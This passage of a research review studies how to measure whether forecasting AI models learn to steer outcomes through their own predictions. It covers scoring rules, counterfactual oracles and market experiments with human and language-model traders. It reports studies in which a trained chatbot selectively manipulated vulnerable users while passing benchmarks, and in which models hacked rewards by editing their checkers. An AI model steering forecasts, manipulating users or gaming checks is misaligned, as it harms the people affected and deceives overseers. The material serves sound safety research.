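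Questions with several outcomes also rule out a remedy that works for yes/no questions. For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found a family of scoring rules that can hold the inaccuracy below any chosen level. The stakes in these rules rise exponentially with the stated probability, at a rate K, and the inaccuracy is at most α/K, where α is the slope. To keep the inaccuracy below 0.01 at a slope of 0.3, K must be at least 30, and a small error is then penalized about 400 times as heavily when the true probability is 0.7 as when it is 0.5. A model trained this way might forecast poorly around 0.5. The same researchers proved that every rule with such a tight limit has very uneven stakes.

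With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can achieve this, because an answerer can misreport in more than one direction. Some inaccuracy remains possible, and for small slopes it is at least proportional to the slope. Suppose three firms are bidding, and shifting some stated probability from the third firm to the second makes the council more likely to choose the favourite. The misreport slightly lowers the answerer's expected score, but the result becomes easier to predict, which raises the score by more. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that for every scoring rule there is some response under which such a misreport still raises the expected score, because a rule that penalises these shifts more heavily also gives a larger reward for predictability.

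Plain mixing can't produce this example, because each firm's chance depends only on its own stated probability. To study it, the experimenter has to replace the single slope with a table of influence.

### Answers that push the outcome back

A negative slope in the mixing formula gives opposing influence, but the baseline limits how negative the slope can be. With a baseline of 0.7, it can't go below about −0.43, because an answer of 0 would then require a probability above 1.

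Chan also proposed a second model, called reversion, in which extreme answers pull the outcome towards 0.5. The weight on 0.5 is 4(r − 0.5)², which is 0 for an answer of 0.5 and 1 for an answer of 0 or 1. The event's probability is

q = 4(r − 0.5)² × 0.5 + [1 − 4(r − 0.5)²] × p.

The earlier example of an election in which confident supporters stay at home used this formula. It has no adjustable slope, but the experimenter can vary the answer's influence by multiplying the weight by a strength between 0 and 1.

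At full strength and with a baseline of 0.7, the best-scoring answer is about 0.65, which leaves the actual chance at about 0.68. A score-maximising answerer therefore understates the favourite's chances to keep the race predictable, but it would overstate them under drift. Comparing its answers under mixing and drift helps distinguish it from an answerer that is merely overconfident, which would overstate the favourite's chances under both.

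Reversion is harder to interpret because the honest answer changes too. Answering with the baseline of 0.7 produces a chance of 0.67, so 0.7 is no longer accurate. The honest answer is now the fixed point, where the answer equals the chance it produces. This is about 0.675 at full strength and returns to 0.7 as the strength falls to zero, so the experimenter must measure exaggeration from the fixed point for each strength.

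### Numerical questions

For a numerical question, such as how many minutes a trip will take, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* uses a similar formula in which the outcome is a base value plus α times the prediction, plus random noise. This is less convenient for an experiment because the accurate answer changes with α. With a base value of 30 minutes, the accurate answer is 30 at α = 0 but about 43 at α = 0.3. Multiplying the base value by (1 − α), as in the yes/no formula, keeps it at 30.

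Even then, the dial gives the model no reason to steer if the score is the squared error. The forecast changes the average trip time but not the noise, so it can't make the trip easier to predict. The honest forecast scores best at every slope below 1. An experimenter who used this design might praise a model for resisting an incentive that didn't exist. To create that incentive, a numerical dial has to let the answer change the spread of the outcomes, for example by reducing the noise when the forecast is high.

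### Keeping the leverage but removing the reward

If a model exaggerates, the experimenter can test whether the score is the cause by training a second model with the same slope and a different reward. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes scoring only the gap between the forecast, r, and the probability it produces, q. For a yes/no question, this means keeping the penalty (r − q)² and dropping the term that rewards predictability. The honest answer then scores best at every slope below 1. In the field, q would have to be estimated from repeated outcomes, but with mixing the computer has already calculated it. If the second model exaggerates as much as the first, the reward for predictability is probably not the cause.

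A milder control comes from Chan's version of the formula for r*, which includes an audit that is more likely to catch the answerer the further its answer is from the baseline. If the expected penalty is (r − p)² and the slope is 0.3, the best answer to the bridge question falls from 0.85 to about 0.74. Raising the penalty moves it closer to 0.7, but no finite penalty makes it exactly 0.7. Chan doubted that anyone could impose such a penalty on an algorithm in practice, partly because the auditor would have to know p. The experimenter does know p and can subtract the penalty from the reward.

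### Strengths and weaknesses of mixing

Mixing sets the slope exactly, so the slope needs no estimating, and it takes only a few lines of code. It is also simple enough to analyze mathematically. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) studied an even plainer model, in which an event has one probability after a "yes" prediction and another after a "no". They call it "unrealistically simple", but they used it to work out how many predictions it takes to detect an influence, then built on that result for more complicated cases.

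Another advantage is that an honest answer leaves the difficulty of the question unchanged. If the answerer honestly says 0.7, the chance of approval is 0.7 at every slope. Honest models trained at different slopes therefore face equally hard questions, which isn't true under reversion and may not be true with simulated actors.

This holds only for answers that match the baseline, and real models make mistakes. Mixing makes any answer partly self-fulfilling, so mistakes look smaller. Suppose a model isn't trying to steer but answers erratically, giving 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half when the baseline is 0.7. Its average score is 0.75 with no leverage, 0.79 at a slope of 0.5 and 0.83 at full leverage. Compared with always answering 0.7, its errors don't change its average score at a slope of 0.5, and they raise it at higher slopes. Something similar can happen with people. In an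 experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an AI that kept repeating one arbitrary prediction became more accurate as participants adapted to it.

A rising score is therefore no evidence of steering. To see how much of the rise is automatic, the experimenter can run the answers of a model trained with no leverage through the mixing formula at each slope. Only a rise beyond that could come from a change in the answers, and the experimenter still has to check that the model is exaggerating its answers and not just answering more skillfully.

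The most serious weakness of mixing is that it provides no mechanism for the model to understand. Normally a forecast affects a vote because supporters read it and turn up, or because councillors don't want to back a losing project. A model may have learned a good deal about such reactions from its training text. With mixing, the council approves the bridge because a random number was below 0.76. If the experimenter explains the formula, the question becomes partly an algebra problem, and a model may exaggerate because it takes that to be the task. If the experimenter doesn't explain it, the model has to discover its influence by trial and error, which is slow at low slopes. Neither version shows whether the model would recognise its influence over people who read its forecasts. Simulated actors can provide a mechanism, and so can laboratory markets in which prices depend on forecasts.

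## Varying how often the answer counts

Mixing lowers leverage by weakening the effect of every answer. The experimenter can instead keep the effect at full strength but allow it in only some episodes. This suits experiments with readers, human or simulated, because the experimenter can't make a reader react exactly a tenth as strongly but can easily withhold nine answers in ten.

### What the live share counts

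An episode is one question with its answer and resolution. It is scored if the model's reward depends on how well the answer matched the outcome, and live if, in addition, the answer could have changed that outcome. The live share is

s = live scored episodes / all scored episodes.

If some episodes carry more weight in training, the experimenter should calculate the live share by adding up weights instead of counting episodes. Ten live episodes with triple weight and ninety ordinary ones give a live share of 30/120, or 25%.

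The live share can differ greatly from the share of answers that people read. Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts about council votes, and any forecast the council reads can affect its vote.

| Forecasts the council reads | Scored forecasts it reads | Scored forecasts it never sees | Live share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 990 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

In the first row the council reads nearly everything the model writes, but training never rewards the model for influencing a vote. In the last row the council sees only 1% of the forecasts, and the model's whole reward comes from them.

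### Scoring only the answers nobody read

The first row describes a design that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, called a counterfactual oracle. After the model answers, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the system gives the model a reward of zero, shuts it down, and then shows people the answer. Occasionally the draw triggers an "erasure". In that case nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the model's accuracy. The reward is

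R′ = I × R,

where R is a proper score and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. An answer can earn a score only if it had no readers to influence, so the best answer is an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the system erased the forecast, each company earned a fixed profit between 0 and 25. When investors and customers saw it, the company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company with a fixed profit of 6 and a forecast of 6 earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. An accurate public forecast for that company would have been 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but training did not push the network toward it. Its forecasts had an actual leverage of 0.6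 and a rewarded leverage of zero.

The design works only for questions that still resolve when nobody reads the answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work and the system erases the reply, somebody still has to test the treatment, or the model has nothing to learn from. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* also describes a "low-bandwidth" oracle with a live share of 100%, meaning that people read every answer before the outcome is known. Its safety depends on restricting the model to a short list of harmless answers, but the model may still have plenty of influence over the outcome. If the list contains company names and the question is which share price will rise most, naming a company can attract buyers who make the answer true.

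In *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, an online discussion of the design, two commenters question the zero reward given after a published answer. One worries that if erasures are rare, the many zeros could stop the model from learning the right thing. The other asks why the system doesn't skip the training update instead. Skipping is the better choice, because a reward that is the same for every answer favours none of them on average but adds noise to many training methods. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasure into the model the system plans with, so the system chooses its answer as if nobody would read it, and every real answer can be read.

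### When other answers leak in

Erasing one answer does not help much if people can read a similar one elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after erasing the first oracle's answer. The first oracle might anticipate this and forecast what will happen after people read the second oracle's answer. Getting a forecast for a world without any oracle's influence requires erasing both answers.

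The same thing can happen even if nobody asks the question twice. Suppose two newspapers use copies of one model to forecast the bank run, and each independently erases 1% of its forecasts. When one paper erases a forecast, the other still prints its own 99% of the time. Almost every score therefore depends on what depositors did after reading a copy's answer. Repeated training on these scores can lead both copies to forecast 0.9, which is accurate only because depositors believe it.

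Neither copy gains by changing its own erased answer, so each has an individual slope of zero. But training changes the copies together, and a method that selects the best-scoring version of the model would reward their joint influence. Using the same random draw for both newspapers fixes this, because they then erase their forecasts together.

### Why share times slope is what matters

To raise the live share above zero, the experimenter scores some episodes in which people did read the answer. Suppose a share s of the scored episodes is live, with slope α, and the rest have slope 0. If the model can't tell which are live, it gives the same answer, r, in both kinds of episode. The chance of "yes" is then p + α(r − p) in a live episode and p in any other.

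For a fixed answer, the score has only two possible values, A if the event happens and B if it doesn't. When the event has probability q, the expected score is

qA + (1 − q)B.

This is a straight line in q. Averaging the expected scores of live and other episodes therefore gives the same result as averaging their probabilities first and then working out the score. The average probability is

s[p + α(r − p)] + (1 − s)p = p + sα(r − p),

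which is the mixing formula with slope sα. A live share s with slope α therefore gives the same expected score as a slope of sα in every episode. The argument holds for every answer and every scoring rule, so the best-scoring answer is also the same.

The two arrangements give the same distribution of scores, not just the same average, because each answer leads to "yes" equally often under both. A training method that uses only questions, answers and scores therefore cannot distinguish them, and the model should learn equally fast under both.

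The experimenter has to choose live episodes independently of the question, or the AI could identify them from the question. Many training methods compare several answers to the same question, in which case each answer needs its own random draw for whether it is live. If the reward is a calculated average score rather than the score on one simulated outcome, the calculation should use the average probability above.

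The result also holds for curved responses and for questions with several outcomes. For a response function f, the average response is p + s[f(r) − p], so a live share of s multiplies every slope and the reachable range by s. Jumps shrink too, but they are not smoothed out. With a live share of 25%, the residents' campaign against the bridge lowers the chance of approval by 0.1 on average instead of 0.4, but the drop still comes at a forecast of 0.8.

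### Three designs with the same product

The experimenter can get an average slope of 0.1 on the bridge question, where the baseline is 0.7, by making 10% of episodes live at a slope of 1, 50% live at a slope of 0.2, or all of them live at a slope of 0.1.

If the model can't tell which episodes are live, its best answer is 0.725 in all three designs. Under the first design, that answer raises the chance of approval from 0.7 to 0.725 in one episode in ten. Under the second, it raises the chance to 0.705 in half the episodes, and under the third, to 0.7025 in every episode. The average chance of approval across episodes is therefore 0.7025 in all three designs.

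If something in the question reveals whether the answer will affect the outcome, the model can answer honestly when it has no effect and exaggerate when it does.

| Live share | Slope when live | Best answer, live episodes hidden | Best answer in marked live episodes | Average gain from steering, hidden | Average gain from steering, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.725 | 1.00 | 0.0005 | 0.0210 |
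| 50% | 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.767 | 0.0005 | 0.0013 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The mark makes no difference in the third design, where every episode is live. In the first design, it makes the gain from steering 42 times as large, and the model's best policy is to answer 0.7 in nine episodes out of ten and make approval certain in the tenth. Reporting only "an average slope of 0.1" would hide this difference, so papers should give the live share and the slope separately.

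Even an unreliable mark can have a large effect. When the model is unsure whether an episode is live, the slope that determines its best answer is

α × (probability that the episode is live, given everything the model can see).

Suppose that in the first design the phrase "for the council's briefing" appears in 90% of live episodes and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 episodes, 90 live ones and 90 others contain the phrase. Half of the episodes with the phrase are live, so the slope there is 0.5 and the best answer is 1.0. Only about 1% of the episodes without it are live, and the best answer there is barely above 0.7. The average slope is still 0.1, but in 18% of episodes the best answer is a large exaggeration.

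*Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* quotes a safeguard proposed by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, which is to choose the training episodes only after the model has answered. If the model can't predict the choice, it can't treat training episodes differently. An experimenter can draw the live episodes in the same way, but may still need to hide other clues.

### Why numerical questions are different

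The proof relies on the fact that a single probability fully describes a yes/no outcome. Numerical outcomes can have the same average but different spreads, and the squared error depends on both.

Suppose half the scored forecasts are live for the company with a fixed profit of 6. A forecast of r leads to a profit of 4.2 + 0.6r when investors see it and 6 when they don't, an average of 5.1 + 0.3r. If the profit were instead 5.1 + 0.3r in every episode, a forecast of about 7.3 would be exactly right every time. With the half-live design, the same forecast leads to a profit of about 8.6 half the time and 6 the other half, so it is never right.

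The best forecast in the half-live design is about 6.6, provided that training credits the model with its effect on profits. It is lower because the expected squared error includes an extra term,

s(1 − s) × (gap between the live and the other outcome)²,

and lowering the forecast brings the two profits closer together. The extra term disappears when s is 0 or 1 and is largest, for a given gap, when half the episodes are live. An experimenter who wants to keep the equivalence can ask for the probability of each range of profits and mix those probabilities into the outcome, as with a question about which of five firms will win a contract.

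### A model that found the exploitable 2%

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the nearest experiment with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users and varied how many of those users would reward harmful replies. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that already had safety training.

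In the part of the experiment that varied this share, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and users described problems such as gambling, drinking or anger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' backgrounds and opening messages. A copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct then rated the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Each round of training used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and the next round repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

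Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that endorsed their harmful habits. The others preferred replies that were kind but set limits. The chatbot could see notes on each user, describing gameable users as gullible or dependent on the therapist and the others as independent.

The shares of gameable users included 100%, 50%, 10% and 2%. When all users were gameable, the chatbot learned within a few rounds of training to encourage their habits. With 10%, it endorsed one user's drug use when the notes called him dependent, but urged him to resist when the notes gave him more independent traits. With 2%, it still learned to pick out the gameable users and behave harmfully only with them. Carroll said in a talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, that it treated the other 98% appropriately, or much as it had before training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception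 When Optimizing LLMs*, a post about the work, reports almost no difference between the shares in how harmfully the chatbot treated gameable users.

The calculation for marked episodes would predict this. On the bridge question, a marked live episode with a slope of 1 rewards an answer of 1.0 whether such episodes make up 2% of the total or all of it. The comparison is limited because the chatbot was rewarded for approval rather than accuracy. Its replies also affected every user's rating, so the experiment varied the share of episodes in which harmful influence was rewarded rather than the share in which the model had any influence.

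Williams and colleagues also varied the clues to which half of the users were gameable. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it did with the notes about gullibility, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. When the two groups began with identical messages, the chatbot had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart, and it made many mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

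The researchers expected those two figures to depend on the proportion of gameable users, since an unsure chatbot has to consider how likely a harmful reply is to please. This reasoning, which also underlies the formula for an unreliable mark, suggests that a low share should offer some protection when clues are weak, but the researchers did not report testing this at 2%. An experiment with a forecaster is still needed that holds the slope fixed, varies the live share, and runs each setting with and without a mark.

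Standard tests did not reveal the targeting when 2% of users were gameable. The trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model on benchmarks for flattery and toxic language. An average over all episodes would similarly hide a forecaster's exaggeration if it occurred only in the 2% that are live, so the experimenter should measure steering separately in live and other episodes. The harmful behaviour also largely persisted when safety datasets made up as much as 75% of the training data.

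A forecaster may not behave like the simulated therapist. A more recent paper, *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* by Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, tested six frontier models in six environments, using 13,590 scenarios. It ranked the models by how often they manipulated others, and the rankings in different environments were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055. The 2% result shows that training can teach a model to target rare opportunities, but the share at which a forecaster would start doing so has to be measured in forecasting.

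### Rare examples and late learning

The post on the chatbot experiment suggests that the number of exploitable examples matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If this is right, 100,000 episodes with a live share of 2% give a model about as much to learn from as 2,000 episodes that are all live, provided the live episodes are marked.

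*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models had to combine given numbers into a target value and write the solution in a program, but they could also edit the program that checked the solution. The team first trained them on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, of which fewer than 190 (about 1.2%) cheated. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward any solution that passed the check.

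Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained by reinforcement learning alone. Several others did so after seeing the worked examples, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems. When the team removed the cheating examples beforehand, that model's cheating stayed near zero. But Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after seeing the cheating examples.

The team then fixed the number of worked examples at 2,000 and set the share that showed cheating at 5%, 10% or 20%. In all three models, cheating appeared latest with the 5% share. For Llama-3.2-3B this was only a delay, and cheating eventually reached about 80% with every share. In the two Qwen models the difference lasted, and cheating levelled off at about 19% and 40% with the 5% share, compared with 45–52% with the higher shares.

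Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of cheating examples matters, whereas earlier research on data poisoning found that a fixed number of bad examples was enough whatever the size of the dataset. However, the number of cheating examples also rose in this test, from 100 to 400, so the test can't separate the effect of number from that of proportion. The test also varied how often the model saw cheating before reinforcement learning. Every later problem offered a chance to cheat, so the live share stayed at 100%.

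How often a model cheats at the start also poorly predicts when cheating will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems, covering 33 combinations of model and training settings. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers involved cheating. Some models that cheated more at the start took much longer to reach onset. Changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of answers sampled per problem also changed when onset occurred. Sampling more answers could make it earlier, probably because rare cheating had more chances to appear and earn a reward.

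Runs with identical settings also differed. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs to estimate the median onset of five others with the same settings, the estimate was off by 24% on average. A single run that ends without steering is therefore weak evidence that its live share is safe.

A low live share should delay learning because fewer exaggerations affect their own outcomes. Suppose each training step scores 256 answers, the usual number in those runs, and the model initially exaggerates in one answer out of 100. With a live share of 100%, two or three exaggerations per step affect their own outcomes. With 2%, this happens about once in 20 steps, so the model needs fifty times as many steps to produce the same number of them. If live episodes are marked, the reward for exaggerating in each of them is unchanged, so the model may eventually steer just as strongly.

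If live episodes are hidden, a lower share also lowers the best-scoring answer, and the incentive shrinks faster than the share. With 1% of episodes live at full slope, steering on the bridge question gains about 0.000004 per episode, compared with 0.0021 if live episodes are marked. A model may stay honest in the hidden version because it had almost nothing to gain, and in the marked version because it did not train for long enough.

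A result at a low live share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the run. The experimenter should report the total number of scored episodes, the number of live ones, and whether steering was still increasing when training stopped. Plotting steering against training steps, and again against live episodes seen so far, helps to compare live shares. If the curves for different shares coincide when plotted against live episodes, a lower share has only delayed learning. If they level off at different heights, a lower share has also reduced how much the model steers.

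Runs that end before steering appears need their own label. Deng and colleagues set the onset of these runs to the last step, which makes the median easy to calculate but makes a run that never reached the threshold look like one that reached it at the end. A result such as "no onset by step 400 in seven of ten runs" avoids this confusion and allows that a longer run might have reached the threshold.

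## Simulating actors who react to the answer

With simulated actors, the forecast influences the council through the actors' reactions, a mechanism that mixing lacks. The experimenter sets up the actors, and their behavior determines the slope.

### From readers to a slope

The slope depends on how many actors see the forecast, how much they trust it, what they can do, and how their actions combine. Suppose the bridge has a baseline of 0.7, and the town has 1,000 simulated residents who want it built and initially put its chances at 0.7. Half of them read the forecast, and each reader moves their own estimate 40% of the way towards the published one. Residents prefer to back a project that looks likely to succeed, so a resident whose estimate rises by 10 percentage points becomes 3 points more likely to write to the council. Each extra letter adds half a percentage point to the chance of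 approval.

If the answerer says 0.9, the 500 readers raise their estimates from 0.7 to 0.78. Each becomes 2.4 points more likely to write, so the council receives 12 extra letters on average, and the chance of approval rises to 0.76. Multiplying the settings together gives the slope:

1,000 residents × 0.5 who read × 0.4 trust × 0.3 letters per unit of belief × 0.005 per letter = 0.3.

The response is the same as mixing at a slope of 0.3, so the best-scoring answer is again 0.85. Halving any one of the settings halves the slope, so the experimenter can use any of them to adjust the influence. Readership is usually the easiest to control, because the experimenter can withhold the forecast from some of the actors. Every forecast then still has some readers, and every episode has the same weaker slope, whereas with a live share of 50%, half of the forecasts have no readers.

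Some residents may oppose the bridge, and a confident forecast may prompt them to write letters too. Their letters count against the bridge, so if supporters contribute a slope of 0.3 and opponents contribute −0.4, the overall slope is −0.1.

The accurate answer also depends on the residents' initial beliefs. If they had started at 0.5, even a forecast of 0.7 would encourage them and raise the chance of approval to 0.76. The accurate answer would then be about 0.79, and the experimenter would have to measure exaggeration from that value.

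Votes do not add up the way letters do. Suppose the forecast directly influences fifteen councillors who vote independently and decide by majority. If the chance of approval is 0.7, each councillor votes yes with a probability of about 0.57. A forecast that makes every councillor 1 point more likely to vote yes then makes approval about 2.8 points more likely, because the vote is often close. If each councillor already votes yes with a probability of 0.8, approval is almost certain, and the same 1-point increase adds only 0.14 points. A majority rule can therefore nearly triple an influence or almost remove it, even when individual councillors react the same way.

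### Computerised traders

Economists have run experiments of this kind since the early 1990s, with people as the forecasters. In these learning-to-forecast experiments, participants only forecast a price, and the experimenters pay them for accuracy. Computerised traders act on the forecasts, and their trades set the price. Much like an AI answerer, the participants influence the outcome only through their answers.

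The clearest example is an experiment from 2003, which Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004) described in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* and published as a journal article in 2009. They divided 78 participants into thirteen markets of six people, and each market ran for 50 rounds. Six of the markets used the rule

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise,

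and the other seven used

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise.

The noise was small, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both rules have a fixed point at 60, which economists call the fundamental price. The slope is −20/21 (about −0.95) under the first rule and +20/21 (about +0.95) under the second. Each person's forecast makes up a sixth of the average, so the slope for a single forecaster is about −0.16 under the first rule and +0.16 under the second.

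In the negative market, computerised producers make more of a good when they expect a higher price, which pushes the price down. In the positive market, computerised investors buy more of an asset when they expect its price to rise, which pushes the price up. A simulated market maker moves the price in proportion to the gap between demand and supply. Heemeijer and colleagues chose the remaining numbers so that the previous price cancels out of both markets' price formulas, and the two markets differ almost only in the sign of the slope.

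In the negative markets, prices swung widely at first and then settled near 60, usually well before the tenth round. In the positive markets, participants' forecasts converged almost at once, but usually not at 60. Prices drifted slowly above and below 60, and some markets showed no clear sign of settling there by the end.

Participants in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum. If all six forecast 80 in a positive market, the price comes out at about 79, so everyone is nearly right even though the price is far from 60. In a negative market, the same forecasts produce a price of about 41. Pay fell with the square of the error and reached zero at an error of 7, so a forecast of 80 loses about 2% of the maximum pay in the positive market and all of it in the negative one. When the joint slope is near +1, almost any shared forecast comes nearly true, and participants have little reason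 to correct it.

The positive market's slope is also easy to adjust through the interest rate. The slope equals 1/(1 + interest rate), because investors who can earn more interest elsewhere will pay less for the same expected price. The experiment used a rate of 5%, which gives a slope of 20/21. A rate of 25% would give 0.8, but the constant 3 in the formula would have to become 15 to keep the fixed point at 60.

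These experiments do not show whether people steer, because paying by squared error gave nobody a reason to steer within a round, as with numerical questions under mixing. To study steering, the experimenter could keep the computerised traders and ask for the probability that the price will end above 65. An extreme answer could then make the outcome it predicts more certain.

### Changing the mix of forecasters

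Evans, Hommes and colleagues (2022), in *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, varied the strength of the feedback instead of its sign. They placed 240 people in groups of ten and asked them to forecast the price of chickens in eggs, which served as the currency. Every chicken laid a fixed number of eggs per period, and each period had a 5% chance of a bird flu outbreak that would kill all the chickens and end the market. Computerised trading turned each forecast into purchases or sales. The participants knew that higher forecasts led to higher prices, but not by how much.

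Some participants forecast the price one period ahead, and others forecast the average over the next ten periods. The computer traded for the second group as if they were planning ten periods ahead. In the underlying model, these longer-term traders respond more strongly to a forecast than short-term traders do, but they respond even more strongly to the current price. They sell quickly when the price rises, so the market follows forecasts less closely overall.

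| Long-horizon forecasters | Joint slope | Markets that moved closer to the fundamental price | Markets that could not be told apart from it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.95 | 7 of 18 (39%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| 3 of 10 | 0.861 | 11 of 18 (61%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| 5 of 10 | 0.819 | 10 of 13 (77%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| 10 of 10 | 0.746 | 13 of 14 (93%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |

The last two columns come from a statistical estimate of where each price would have settled if the market had continued. With only short-horizon forecasters, some prices climbed to several times the fundamental value and then crashed. Three long-horizon forecasters out of ten were enough to make prices significantly steadier and significantly closer to the fundamental value. Increasing their number to five helped further, but going from five to ten made no significant difference to either measure.

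Evans and colleagues conclude that even a modest share of long-horizon forecasters stabilises the market. This fairly describes the trend, but with three such forecasters, more than a third of markets still failed to move closer to the fundamental price. The slope falls unevenly as long-horizon forecasters are added, with the first three accounting for 44% of its total fall from 0.95 to 0.746.

The different horizons in the experiment changed how people forecast as well as the slope. More than half of the short-horizon participants extended recent price trends, while over a third of the long-horizon participants adjusted their previous forecast partway towards the latest price. The same difference appeared within mixed markets, where both groups saw identical prices. The steadier prices could therefore come from weaker feedback, less trend-following, or both.

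Separately, *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games* (2010) found that feedback strength explains why people settle quickly on the equilibrium in guessing games but slowly or never in forecasting markets. Anyone using simulated actors to vary the answerer's influence should change the actors and leave the answerer's task alone, or the same ambiguity will return.

### Language models as forecasters and as traders

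Computerised traders follow a formula, so their reactions are easy to predict. Actors who choose for themselves can behave differently even in the same market. *Bubble Formation and (In)efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and Optimise Experiments* (Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz) compared people who only forecast prices with people who chose how much to buy or sell. Prices strayed from the fundamental value in both cases, but further when people chose the quantities.

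A language model can make such choices from a description of the situation. Much of the existing research, however, uses language models as the forecasters and leaves the trading to formulas. For example, *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) repeated the Heemeijer markets with six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in place of the six participants. It is evidence about how models forecast when forecasts affect prices, but only indirect evidence about how they would react to someone else's forecast.

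Both models reproduced the main difference between the markets, following trends only in the positive ones, as people did. The researchers estimated how much of the last price change each forecaster expected to continue. For people, the average was 0.67 in positive markets and zero in negative ones. With suitable settings, GPT-4 settled near 60 in the negative markets within 10 to 15 rounds. People took about 10 rounds and GPT-3.5 about 25.

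The models' forecasting strategies varied less than people's. In positive markets, people fell into two groups. One extended the trend from the last price, and the other also gave weight to its own earlier forecasts. The models did not divide this way. Their behaviour also depended on how many of their own previous messages they could see. When GPT-4 saw only one, its markets did not settle, even though the prompt always included the full price history.

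The models' explanations did not always match their numbers. In one GPT-3.5 market, the price stopped rising when one copy cut its forecast by 2.5, but that copy wrote that it expected the price to go up. An experimenter should therefore record what each actor did and treat its stated reason with caution.

More recent models differ so much from one another that one model's results are a poor guide to another's. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen of them as forecasters in a similar market with a slope of 20/21 and a fundamental price of 60. Five produced bubbles, meaning prices above 300 for at least three rounds in a row. Three always forecast 60 or very close to it, and the other seven did neither. People had produced bubbles in five of six such markets.

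Mixing the models made the outcome hard to predict. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times, changing only the random seed. A bubble formed in about half of the runs, although only two of the six models produced bubbles when every forecaster in the market was the same model. Prices sometimes stayed stable for 25 rounds before a bubble began.

The models also adapted to each other. Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 when all six forecasters were copies of it, but followed the trend when the other five were copies of Qwen3-14B, a model prone to bubbles. It then earned more than they did, and bubbles rose and burst faster than with six copies of Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend when grouped with five copies of Qwen3-14B, but its more cautious forecasts slowed the bubbles down. One actor in six can change how a simulated population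 behaves, so it isn't safe to measure each model's reaction separately and add up the results.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had copies of six language models trade shares with a fundamental value of 14 each, after giving them cash and shares to start with. The average squared gap between price and value ranged from about 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 26 for GPT-3.5, compared with about 430 for the average price in markets of human traders. The models' final wealth also varied less than people's. Henning and colleagues therefore advise against using language models to imitate human markets.

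*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested fourteen models in nearly the same market and found that some produced much larger bubbles. The average squared gap was 114 for Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.05 for its successor, Llama 3.3 70B. Updating the actors to a newer model version may therefore change the leverage even if every other setting stays the same.

The traders in that experiment also stated their own price forecasts, and they acted on them much more reliably than human investors acted on their expectations in earlier research. Ouyang and Sui suggest this is because the model decides what to buy right after writing its forecast. People procrastinate, forget, or don't think a trade is worth the trouble. Simulated residents who read a forecast and must respond at once might similarly react more strongly than real ones, giving the answerer too much influence.

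Ouyang and Sui also changed the traders' instructions. Telling every trader to follow price trends made bubbles larger, and telling them to concentrate on the fundamental value made them smaller. This suggests that prompts can tune simulated actors, but it doesn't show how much those actors would trust an answerer, because the traders reacted to past prices and their own forecasts and were never shown an outside forecast.

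An experiment about the bridge could supply that missing step. Each of 100 language-model residents would receive a short biography, some facts about the bridge and the published forecast, then choose to write to the council, attend a meeting or do nothing. A program would convert their choices into a chance of approval. The experimenter could vary trust by describing the forecaster's past record as excellent, ordinary or poor, and vary readership by removing the forecast from some of the prompts. The same residents should also choose without any forecast, to set the baseline.

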